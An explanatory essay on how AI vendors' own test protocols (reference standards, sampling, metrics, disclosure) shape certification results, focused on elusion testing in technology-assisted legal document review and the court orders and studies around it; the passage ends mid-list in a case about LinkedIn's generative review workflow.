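# When AI vendors write the tests used to certify their own products

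## How a test protocol decides the result

Vendors, the companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually test them before anyone else can. In several fields, the vendor's own test is also the main evidence other people have when they decide whether to rely on the product. Vendors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are more often called developers. Before running a test, a vendor has to decide what to measure, which cases to use, whose judgement to compare the results against, what score is high enough, and what to report. The written rules on these points are called the validation protocol. Two honest testers can get very different scores for the same system if they use different protocols.

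Test scores inform different decisions in different fields. Parties to a lawsuit often have to hand over relevant documents, and when there are millions, lawyers use software to decide which to produce. The vendor's evidence helps persuade a judge to accept the process. Universities use test results when buying proctoring software, which watches students by webcam during online exams and flags possible cheating. In medicine, a regulator may clear a tool for sale, or a hospital may just start using it. The developer of a frontier model decides for itself whether to release it, generally under a safety framework (its own published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds one). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found few firm commitments to outside audit in these frameworks. In all four fields, people loosely use "certification" to mean that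 somebody has accepted the system as good enough.

Standards bodies define "certification" much more narrowly. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the international definitions. In a first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital assessing an alarm it may buy. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of both supplier and user. Only a third party's statement that a product meets requirements counts as certification, while a supplier's own statement is a "declaration". By these definitions, a vendor cannot certify its own product, and much of what is called certification in AI is a declaration that somebody else has accepted.

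*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires less independence, defining a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Neither definition specifies who writes the protocol, so a vendor can hire an outside laboratory to run a test the vendor wrote.

### One tool, two scores

To score a system a tester needs a set of right answers, which testers call the reference standard or ground truth. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines it, in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. Opinion and practice in the field settle which method that is. With a reference standard in hand the tester can count true positives (cases that the system flags, and should), false negatives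 (cases that it misses) and false positives (false alarms). Two measures follow:

sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Sensitivity, called recall in document review, is the share of true cases that the system finds. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of the system's alarms that are correct. A pass mark is the score the system must reach, such as a sensitivity of 75%.

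Suppose a tool screens 10,000 cases, of which 500 are truly positive, and raises 600 alarms, 300 of them correct. Its sensitivity is 60% and its precision is 50%. But the vendor's reference standard counts only 350 of the 500 as positive, perhaps because it defines the condition by a code in the patient's record and staff never entered the code for the other 150. The tool finds 280 of those 350, so the vendor reports a sensitivity of 80%.

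| | Against all 500 true cases | Against the vendor's 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 300 | 280 |
| Missed | 200 | 70 |
| False alarms | 300 | 320 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Precision | 50% | 47% |

Every figure in the right-hand column is accurate under the vendor's definition, and with a pass mark of 75% the tool passes. The tool finds only 20 of the 150 cases outside the vendor's standard. It misses the other 130, which the vendor counts as true negatives. Precision drops slightly, but a vendor can leave it out of the report.

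A narrow standard raises a tool's score only when it leaves out cases that the tool is more likely to miss. If the tool had found 210 of the 350 cases, its score would have stayed at 60%. An increase is likely when the tool and the standard draw on the same records. The dispute over a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is partly about a definition of this kind.

Checking the vendor's arithmetic would not expose the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors do both evaluation, which measures a system against a relevant standard, and verification, which checks whether a developer's claims are true. An outsider who did only verification would recount the 280 and the 350 and confirm the 80%.

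### The decisions in a protocol

Every test protocol involves six decisions, whether or not anyone writes them down: what to count, which cases to include, which reference standard to use, which metric and threshold to apply, what to publish, and who may repeat the test. A vendor can use any of them to improve its result without making a false statement.

A test can be sound and still measure the wrong thing. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers only the electrical safety of the cord, nobody has tested the heating element, and a buyer learns little from a pass about whether the pot is safe. Similarly, a vendor might test how often its proctoring software notices a second face in the room, because that is easy to measure, when the university wants to know how often it catches cheating. Vendors may do this unintentionally. The International Network for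 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, warns that automatic scoring draws testers towards whatever a machine can easily score.

The choice of cases can change a score just as much. The FDA describes studies that include very healthy people and people with severe disease but leave out the harder-to-diagnose patients in between, and so overstate performance in actual use. It also advises against discarding unclear results. In document review, the elusion test is similarly selective because it samples only the documents that the software set aside.

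The proportion of positive cases also affects the result. When a condition is rare, testers sometimes add extra positives to a study. If the invented tool were tested, unchanged, on 10,000 cases of which half were positive, it would find 3,000 of the 5,000 positives and raise about 158 false alarms among the 5,000 negatives. Its precision would be 95% instead of 50%. A vendor could truthfully report the 95% figure, but at a hospital where one patient in twenty has the condition, half the alarms would still be false.

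The result also depends on whether the tester has seen the cases before. Developers of language models adjust the prompts (the instructions the model receives) and other settings until scores improve, which makes scores on those same cases too high. The International Network counts failing to separate tuning cases from final test cases among the most common and consequential mistakes in such work.

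Besides defining the reference standard too narrowly, a vendor can let its own system influence which answers count as correct. The FDA gives an example with 220 patients, in which a new test and an older, imperfect method agree on 211, or 95.9%. The tester checks only the nine disagreements with a better method and corrects the older method's errors. The better method supports the new test in eight of the nine, which raises agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both methods were wrong in seven of the 211 agreements, which nobody rechecked. The new test actually finds 44 of 51 true cases, a sensitivity of 86%, while the corrected table would give 45 of 46, or 98%. Rechecking only disagreements can never lower the agreement score, and the FDA points out that even deciding them by coin flip would raise it. Human reviewers produce the same effect in AI testing if they recheck only the cases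 where they and the software disagree.

The result also depends on the choice of metric. Most screening tools produce a score, and someone sets the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, and which error is worse depends on the tool's purpose. The International Network gives the example of hiring, where an employer who fears missing strong candidates wants recall, and one who wants to keep out unqualified candidates wants precision. A vendor that chooses the metric after seeing the results can emphasize whichever one looks better.

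Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is an especially poor guide when true cases are rare. The invented tool is right about 300 positives and 9,200 negatives, which makes it 95% accurate. A tool that never raised an alarm would also be 95% accurate, because it would be right about all 9,500 negatives. With language models, the score can also depend on how many attempts the tester allows. A model that solves a task on one try in five scores 20% if the tester averages over tries. If the tester allows five independent tries and counts at least one success as a pass, the same model scores about 67%.

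Vendors also decide what to publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded reports on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to make sense of the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject, while a developer's release report scored zero on every subject it left out. The scale also measures detail, not the quality of the test. The interviews are more telling. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said companies don't report environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

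Missing settings are a more general omission. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on AI models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark (a standard test) and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider needs to rerun the test. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In those cases, the developers had supplied none of the basic settings, and the outsiders had supplied only 16.6% of them.

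A second tester would catch many of these choices, but there usually isn't one. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Chance and differences in set-up will explain some of these gaps, and the figures are not enough to determine how much is due to self-interest. For many systems, the vendor decides whether anyone can repeat a test. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers determine who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024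 asking for legal protection for such work.

### The case for vendor-written tests

A vendor knows how its system works, holds the data, and can test long before there is a product to sell, when faults are cheaper to fix. Only the vendor can supply some of the facts, and Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues give as examples the origin of training data, development costs and the labour of content moderators. Kim and colleagues describe the choice between inside and outside auditors as a trade-off, since outsiders may lack critical information and insiders may have a conflict of interest.

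Outsiders may also test badly. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), on testing whether a system works equally well for different groups of people, says that outside tests may have more credibility and that outsiders can bring expertise the developer lacks. But it adds that they may have less money and test less thoroughly. Unskilled testing can understate what a system does. The International Network notes that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a good one, and that third-party testers will often be short of resources.

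Governments cannot readily take over test design from vendors. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators rarely have the specialist knowledge to design the criteria, and it praises several developers' tests of how their models handle sensitive content as sophisticated and transparent. It still concludes that a company cannot credibly evaluate its own product, though it also proposes its own method to fill the gap.

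The best-known official statement of this balance is *Independent Evaluations*, a chapter in the 2024 AI accountability report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). It calls internal evaluations "more mature and robust currently" than independent ones and appropriate for many companies. The support for that judgement is thin, because the comments NTIA cites come from four business associations and one software company, Workday, all with an interest in the answer. Outsiders and insiders still had not agreed on good practice two years later. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which advised both developers and third parties, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

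NTIA also considered the case for keeping internal evaluations private, as firms often do. BSA, a software trade association, told the agency that compulsory publication would make these evaluations less thorough. That is plausible, but it supports private testing as a way to improve a product, and gives buyers little reason to rely on a result they cannot inspect. NTIA thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, told the agency that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest".

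Another reason to want vendors to test is that somebody has to carry the burden of proof. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), another chapter of the report, NTIA says that companies that release AI systems should have to prove that the systems work as claimed. It suggests independent certification as one way to do so for some systems. It considers compulsory certification for every AI system impractical, and it acknowledges the worry that licensing would protect large companies from new competitors.

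Other industries sometimes accept a supplier's word. Carnahan and Phelps say that suppliers' declarations are generally for cases where a failure would do little harm, where the law punishes the sale of noncompliant products, or where someone can take those products off the market. A missed case of sepsis or a false accusation of cheating does serious harm, so a vendor's declaration for a product that can make such errors needs to be backed by effective penalties and a working way to withdraw the product.

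## Legal document review: a test that cannot see some errors

A party to a lawsuit usually searches its own files for the documents that the other side has requested. The other side cannot see what the search missed, so everyone depends on an estimate of its recall, the share of relevant documents it found. A lawyer's impression of recall is unreliable. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O’Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced searchers stopped once they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, when they had actually found 20%.

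In large cases, it is rarely practical for lawyers to read every document. At 300 documents a day, one reviewer would need about nine years to read a million. Lawyers therefore use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software picks the documents that people read. The software's vendor may also recommend how to check the result, and one leading vendor recommended a check that leaves out a large class of mistakes.

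### How the review and its check work

The most widely used form of TAR is probably continuous active learning, which runs as a loop:

1. Lawyers give the software a few example documents, some responsive (within the other side's request) and some not.
2. The software scores every document for how likely it is to be responsive, and sends the highest-scoring ones to human reviewers.
3. The reviewers read each document and code it responsive or not responsive.
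4. The software treats these codes as correct answers, learns from them, and scores the remaining documents again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until few responsive documents are turning up, and the review stops.

O'Halloran and colleagues, for example, told reviewers to stop after three consecutive batches of 200 documents in which fewer than 5% were responsive.

At that point every document is in one of three groups. Reviewers have coded some as responsive, and the party hands these over unless a legal privilege protects them. Reviewers have read and rejected others. Nobody has read the rest, because the software scored them too low.

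An elusion test samples only the unread group. Reviewers read a random selection, typically about 2,400 documents, and count the responsive ones. The tester then scales that share up to the whole unread group and calculates recall:

missed documents = unread documents × responsive share of the sample

recall = documents coded responsive ÷ (documents coded responsive + missed documents)

This calculation is right only if the reviewers made no mistakes. It counts documents they wrongly coded as responsive as successes, and it omits responsive documents they wrongly rejected, because those are in neither the first group nor the third. Both mistakes raise the recall figure. Wrong rejections also harm the review itself, because the software learns from them at step 4 to give similar documents lower scores.

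Douglas Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers on electronic discovery, the exchange of digital documents before trial. His article *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, a professional association in the field, gives a hypothetical example. A party has 5 million documents. Its reviewers read 1 million of them, and a tester then samples each of three groups of documents.

| | Coded responsive | Coded not responsive | Never read |
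|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 (90%) | 200 (40%) | 40 (2%) |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the right-hand column. Two percent of 4,000,000 is 80,000 missed documents, so recall is 250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%.

With all three samples, the tester can correct the counts for the other two groups as well. Only 90% of the 250,000 documents coded responsive really are, which leaves 225,000. Reviewers also rejected 300,000 responsive documents. With the 80,000 in the third group, the collection holds 605,000 responsive documents. The review found 225,000 of them, so recall is 37%.

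Sampling error is too small to explain the drop in recall from 76% to 37%. Forty responsive documents in a sample of 2,000 imply, with 95% confidence, a true share of between about 1.5% and 2.7%, which would put the elusion-only figure between about 70% and 81%. A larger elusion sample would narrow that range but not bring it closer to 37%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the rejected documents, since correcting only the 25,000 documents that reviewers wrongly included would lower recall from 76% to 74%.

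Forrest assumed a high error rate. His hypothetical reviewers rejected more than half of the 525,000 responsive documents they read. If only 5% of the documents they rejected had been responsive, instead of 40%, full-sample recall would be 225,000 ÷ 342,500, or 66%, which is still ten points below the elusion-only figure.

Forrest also notes that, before any sampling, parties often cut a collection down with search terms and then apply TAR to what is left. If the search terms keep 50% of the responsive documents and TAR finds 70% of those, recall for the whole process is 35%. A party that measures only the TAR stage can truthfully report 70%, even if it samples all three groups.

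### The test in a real case

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two methods during a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company, with about $1 billion at stake. The test used 169,000 of the more than 300 million documents in the full collection. Ten barristers, paid at commercial rates, worked through ten broad requests twice, once with a leading vendor's document-review tool and once with a tool built by two of the researchers, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack. The paper does not name the vendor, but Forrest identifies it as Relativity.

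For the vendor's tool, the researchers ran elusion tests that followed the vendor's support documents and training courses, according to *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a companion paper by the same five people (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues). They then had an independent reviewer, who could not see the earlier coding, read a sample drawn from every group of documents. The case settled before they could finish, so full-sample results exist for only six requests.

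| Request | Elusion test, original reviewers | Same elusion sample, independent reviewers | Full sample, O’Halloran and colleagues | Full sample, Harbison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

In O'Halloran and colleagues' paper, the original reviewers' elusion test gave recall estimates 16 to 36 points higher than the full sample did on five of the six requests. A party relying on the elusion test for request 1 would have told the court it had found 94% of the responsive documents, when the better estimate was 65%. On request 4, the elusion test gave the lower estimate. Ignoring reviewers' mistakes can only raise estimated recall, so chance or a difference between readers must explain that result.

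The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The companion paper gives higher full-sample figures for five of the six requests, and on request 3 the gap shrinks from 20 points to one. Neither paper explains the change. The formula in both papers also doesn't make clear how the researchers weighted the groups, which differed greatly in size.

The results also depended heavily on who read the elusion sample. When a second set of reviewers read the same documents, recall fell from 91% to 40% on request 9 and from 89% to 15% on request 10, which has no full-sample result. A few judgements can have this effect because, with a collection of 169,000 documents and a typical sample of about 2,400, each responsive document in the sample represents nearly 70 in the unread group. The vendor's tool had found roughly 1,080 responsive documents for request 9, so one or two responsive documents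 in the sample would put recall at around 90%, and two dozen would put it at 40%.

Reviewers also have reasons to mark few documents responsive. They know the software has already set these documents aside, and each one they mark responsive lowers the score. Harbison and colleagues think reviewers apply much stricter criteria in an elusion test than in the review itself, whether or not they mean to. Request 6 was worded so loosely that reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything in the sample, and its two elusion tests gave recall of 98% and 100%. Independent readers did not reliably solve the problem, since their recall figures were higher than the original reviewers' on requests 3, 4 and 7.

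Full sampling has a similar weakness, because reviewers still have to decide which documents are responsive. When pairs of barristers in the Irish case coded the same documents, they agreed on between 56% and 97% of them, depending on the request. On request 1, one pair agreed on 89%, and another pair, in a second review, agreed on 56%. Harbison and colleagues call full sampling considerably more reliable than elusion testing but "still flawed". *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), by the same team, argues that a recall figure is valid only when the judgements behind it are independent, and useful only for comparing one method with another.

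The researchers had an interest in the result, because they needed to convince an Irish court that Grossman and Cormack's tool was at least as good as the commercial one. Grossman and Cormack's tool had higher recall on all six requests, and the team ran elusion tests only on the commercial tool. Readers should treat this comparison with more caution than the flaw in the elusion formula, which anyone can check by hand.

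### A score of 100% for a review that found 64%

In June 2026 Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave LLP, who had no rival tool to promote, published another comparison in a working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*. They ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents, taken from a public archive of records from the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

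One review used Relativity's older active-learning software with a team of 24 people. The other used its generative tool, aiR for Review. According to Relativity's *aiR for Review* help page, the tool uses written instructions to evaluate each document separately and does not learn from earlier documents. A reviewer's mistake in coding one document therefore cannot affect how the tool evaluates others, but a badly written instruction could affect every document.

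*Results Are In*, Keeling's summary on Relativity's blog, reports that the generative tool found 88% of the responsive documents and the team found 64%. The tool also raised more false alarms. Of the documents it flagged, 29% were responsive, compared with 39% for the team. The tool required about 18 hours of lawyers' time, and the team required 1,123.

The team's own elusion test had put its recall at 100% because the sample of unread documents contained no responsive ones. According to a passage of the paper that Forrest quotes, the software had put the responsive documents in front of people, who then rejected many of them. The elusion test could not detect those mistakes because it sampled only unread documents.

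The 88% and 64% figures depend on the judgment of one expert, who read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results and coded 73 as responsive. The tool found 64 of those 73 documents, and the team found 47. Given sampling error, the tool's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 93%, and the team's from 53% to 74%. The ranges do not overlap, so the tool's lead over this team is probably real, though it could be much larger or smaller than 24 points.

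Those ranges assume that the expert was right every time, but a second stage of the study gives reason to doubt it. The expert reviewed 151 documents that he had rejected and the tool had flagged, this time with the tool's reasoning and citations. He changed ten of them to responsive. *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's critique for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, points out that he also moved six to "borderline". If the ten changes were correct, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%.

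The true number could be higher, because the authors rechecked only one kind of disagreement. They did not recheck documents that the expert had accepted and the tool had rejected, or those that both had rejected. This is a narrower version of the problem in the FDA's example, where a tester rechecks only the cases on which two methods disagree. Any responsive document that the expert, the tool and the team all missed would lower both recall figures.

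The ten changes may not all have been corrections, either. Cameron argues that the tool's fluent, well-cited explanations could simply have persuaded the expert, and no second expert checked who was right. Keeling replies in effect that the expert did not just defer to the software, since he kept his original answer on most of the 151. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show whether the ten changes were correct. Cameron suggests running the test in both directions and having another expert review the first one's decisions, which would help separate correction from persuasion.

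The comparison of hours is also less favourable to the tool than it looks. By extrapolation from the sample, the tool flagged roughly 10,000 documents and the team about 5,400. Someone reading 300 documents a day would need more than 30 days to read the tool's 10,000, so the 18 hours cannot include a human check of everything it flagged. The team's 1,123 hours did include a person reading every document the team selected. A party that handed over the tool's selections unread would save most of that time, but about seven in ten of those documents would be irrelevant.

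### Who was behind the study

Relativity describes the Redgrave study as independent on *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, its download page for the paper. *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026), published by the trade site eDiscovery Today, also describes it that way and discloses that Relativity is a sponsor. The study did have real safeguards. The expert first coded the sample blind, and the human reviewers did not know they were in a study. According to Cameron, the authors also counted close calls against the AI.

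However, both products in the comparison belonged to Relativity, so one of its products would win either way. The human review came from Cimplifi, a company that sells document-review services. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) says that the company hosted the documents and ran the review under Redgrave's supervision. Cimplifi calls itself a "neutral participant" in an announcement that also promotes its own AI-based services.

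None of these accounts mentions who paid for the 1,123 hours of review, or whether Relativity supplied the software for free. Those facts matter more than whether the study is called "independent". Redgrave advises clients on document review, so it has a user's interest in the tools. By the definitions in Carnahan and Phelps's primer, its study looks closer to a second-party assessment than a third-party one.

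Keeling and his Redgrave colleague Ray Mangum also worked on an earlier test of the same tool, which they and their colleagues describe in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (*Journal of Technology Law and Policy*, 2026). The test compared the tool's decisions with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter. The client and an e-discovery vendor helped to select the sample. The published article gives precision of 84.7% and recall of 83.9%. An excerpt released before publication had given about the same precision, 85%, but recall of 89%.

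That study used the human reviewers' coding as its reference standard. A recall of 83.9% means the tool found 83.9% of the documents the reviewers had marked relevant. It does not measure whether the tool found relevant documents they had overlooked. In the Mallinckrodt review, human reviewers overlooked about a third of the relevant documents. If the reviewers in the earlier matter made similar mistakes, the tool would have been marked wrong for finding relevant documents they had missed and right for repeating their errors.

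Keeling told Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* that his team had worked alone or "in partnership with other vendors" to create or test uses of generative AI in law. Such partnerships are a normal way to get access to new software and do not make the results wrong, but they give readers good reason to want the funding and terms of access stated next to the results.

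### What can be said for elusion tests

An elusion test is a good way to check whether the software has left many responsive documents unread, which a lawyer needs to know before stopping a review. If the sample turns up almost nothing, sending more of the unread documents to reviewers would probably waste money. The Redgrave paper defends the 100% result on this ground, saying of the 100% and the 64% that "they answer different questions". It attributes the 64% to the whole process, including the reviewers and the quality control, rather than to the algorithm alone.

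This defence works for the elusion rate, the share of unread documents that are responsive, but not for a recall figure calculated from that rate. Recall describes the whole search, and a responsive document that the software found but a reviewer threw out is no use to the other side in a lawsuit. A vendor could avoid the confusion by reporting the elusion rate without converting it into recall.

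Elusion tests also take less work. In Forrest's example, sampling all three groups means reading 3,000 documents instead of 2,000. At 300 a day, the extra reading takes three to four days, which is trivial in a review where people have already read a million documents. Forrest's sample sizes match those in a 2018 US court order that Grossman drafted as a special master.

The cost is harder to dismiss in smaller cases and when responsive documents are rare. The Redgrave expert had to read 1,000 documents to find 73 responsive ones, and the resulting estimates were still imprecise. Halving the margins of error would have required a specialist to read about 4,000 documents, nearly a tenth of the collection. A party with a modest claim could reasonably object to that expense.

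A compromise that requires less review than the full sample would be to sample the rejected and unread documents but not those coded responsive. In Forrest's example, this adds only 500 documents to the elusion test and gives a recall of 40% (250,000 ÷ 630,000), close to the full-sample figure of 37%. The figures are close because most of the error comes from responsive documents that reviewers rejected. The result would still depend on who read the sample and whether they knew how the first reviewers had coded it.

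Some of Relativity's own staff now recommend wider sampling, at least when a review combines several methods. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a guide to validation for courts and lawyers by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, advises using a single sample across the full collection in such cases. Three of the guide's five authors work for Relativity, so the company's employees are helping to write the advice that judges may use to assess its products.

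## Legal document review: how a test becomes accepted in court

No official body certifies document-review software or the tests lawyers use to show that a review was thorough. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, wrote that in a perfect world a recognised organisation would certify both, but that none had taken on the job. Lawyers had to work out for themselves what was reliable, and vendors' claims were a poor guide. Many vendors had relabelled existing search products as technology-assisted review (TAR) and cited Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study in support, although it had shown good results for only two particular methods.

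By then courts had accepted TAR in general. The *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), published by the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute whose papers judges often cite, traces this acceptance to *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). There Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to approve TAR in a published opinion. The parties had negotiated most of the protocol, and Peck warned that courts were unlikely to approve a method without quality control to verify its results. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2015 decision that called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party use TAR on its own files.

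None of this established how to test a particular review. Judges have decided this case by case, relying on professional guidance, earlier orders and the experts the parties hire.

### Who writes the guidance

The most detailed general guide is probably *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) from EDRM, an electronic-discovery organisation then part of Duke Law School. It names 46 drafters and lists employers for 45 of them. Of those 45, 27 worked for vendors, review-service companies or consultancies, and 18 worked for law firms. Five worked for one review-service company, Consilio, and one worked for Relativity. None of the drafters was an academic or a sitting judge.

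Judges had some influence, but Duke kept editorial control. Fourteen judges attended a conference on the draft, six commented on early versions, and a retired magistrate judge helped review the public comments. The list doesn't show whether the lawyers on it usually produce documents or request them, which would reveal more about their interests than the names of their firms.

In the Bolch Judicial Institute's *EDRM releases guidelines to demystify technology-assisted review* (2019), John Rabiej of Duke said the guidelines' drafters wanted to clear up confusion caused partly by marketing claims. But EDRM (2019) also said it wanted to encourage widespread adoption of technology-assisted review (TAR), which most of the drafters' employers sold or used. The drafters took no position in the guidelines on which version of TAR works better.

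The EDRM guidelines are similarly permissive about validation. *EDRM's TAR Guidelines* (Moreland, 2019), a summary for practitioners, reports that they set no required recall and describe two main ways to estimate it. One samples the whole collection, and the other samples only the documents that the software predicts are not relevant. The second method can miss reviewers' mistakes in the same way as an elusion test. Competitors drafting a document together would find it easier to list both methods than to rule one out.

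The Sedona primer names ten drafters and four liaisons from its steering committee, but not their employers. It also thanks annual sponsors, whose support it calls essential. Peck, who had retired from the bench by then, was one of the liaisons. Two of the drafters, Tara Emory and Robert Keeling, had also worked on EDRM's guidelines, and Keeling later led the Redgrave study.

The primer summarises court decisions and does not recommend practices, but one doctrine it summarises is Sedona's own. Under Sedona Principle 6, the party handing over documents is best placed to choose how to search for them. Judges cite the principle, the primer reports that courts generally follow it, and later judges can cite the primer.

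### A sampling plan spreads

In January 2018 a federal court in Illinois issued an order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. Grossman had drafted it as special master, an outside expert appointed to help the court. The order required samples from all three groups of documents (coded responsive, rejected and unread), in the sizes Forrest uses in his example. It bound only the parties to that case, but lawyers and judges elsewhere began to use it as a model.

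Sampling was also an issue in litigation by passengers who accused Uber of being responsible for sexual assaults. Forrest writes in an article for ACEDS that the court rejected a proposal by Uber to use only an elusion sample. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) records no such proposal. Uber's draft already covered all three groups of documents, and the two sides disagreed mainly about what the plaintiffs could see and do afterwards. Forrest, the plaintiffs' expert in the dispute, cites a later filing under a different lawsuit's case number, so he may be describing another stage of the argument.

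The plaintiffs won most of the dispute over validation. The court let their reviewers check Uber's work by reading the non-privileged documents in the sample without seeing how Uber had coded them, and they could take unresolved disagreements to the judge. Uber also had to discuss how to measure recall across the whole process, including documents that search terms had excluded before the software ran. The court based this on Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer's signature on a response certifies that their own side made a reasonable inquiry.

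In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh clearly rejected elusion-only testing in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation*, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). Express Scripts, which manages prescription-drug benefits, wanted to leave documents that had gone through quality-control review out of its validation sample. Both sides cited *Broiler Chicken*, Express Scripts for its formulas and the plaintiffs for its sampling. Singh sided with the plaintiffs and ordered a sample from the full collection. She was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' metrics, but thought Express Scripts' method could produce "opaque and potentially unreliable" recall figures.

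The two producing parties won and lost on different points:

| | Uber, 2024 | Insulin Pricing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop the review | Fixed rule: at least two batches in a row, totalling 1,000 or more documents, with 10% or fewer responsive | No fixed rule; Express Scripts decides as the review proceeds |
| Recall | Below 80%, the parties discuss further searching | Express Scripts aims for 70% or more, with no binding target |
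| What the other side sees | Non-privileged sample documents, and the figures behind the recall estimate | Responsive, non-privileged sample documents, but not which group each came from |

Neither judge set a pass mark. Under the Uber order, recall below 70% does not necessarily make a review inadequate, and recall of 70% to 80% does not necessarily make it adequate, because the answer depends on what the review missed. That is reasonable, since one missing memo can matter more than a thousand routine emails. It also means that, unless both sides can read the sample, they may argue about the importance of documents that only one of them has seen.

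Protocols also spread from one case to another. In the Uber order, the court cited earlier protocols from litigation over Volkswagen's diesel emissions and 3M's earplugs, two cases in which Forrest had advised the plaintiffs. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2025), the health insurer Cigna and plaintiffs in California agreed to use a TAR protocol written for a lawsuit in Connecticut, and replaced its references to the local court rules. They also agreed that Cigna could use one validation sample for both cases. This saves money, but a flaw in the sample would affect both.

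### Generative review reaches court

Before any court had ruled on generative AI for document review, the 2026 Legalweek conference staged a mock argument about it, using Relativity's aiR for Review as the example. The speakers were Cristin Traylor of Relativity, two lawyers who argued opposite sides of such disputes, and Peck as the judge. Peck ruled that the review's validation statistics made it defensible.

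Cameron, in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, accuses the profession of "letting GenAI mark its own homework". He objects partly that recall and precision don't measure whether an AI tool summarises documents faithfully or explains privilege correctly. That matters when lawyers use a tool for those tasks, but the party waiting for documents mainly wants to know how many are missing, and recall can measure that if the sampling is sound. His complaint about the lack of independent testing is harder to answer. He quotes Grossman as saying that the profession went straight to deployment without independent validation.

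In the first real case, the other side did not even get to see the statistics. *Schulte v. LinkedIn* is an antitrust lawsuit by subscribers to LinkedIn's premium service. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* gives the sequence:

1. In May 2026 LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and disclosed that it would run aiR on the documents those strings selected, 204,444 in all.
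2. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn explained that aiR would decide which documents were responsive and that people would check samples from each category.
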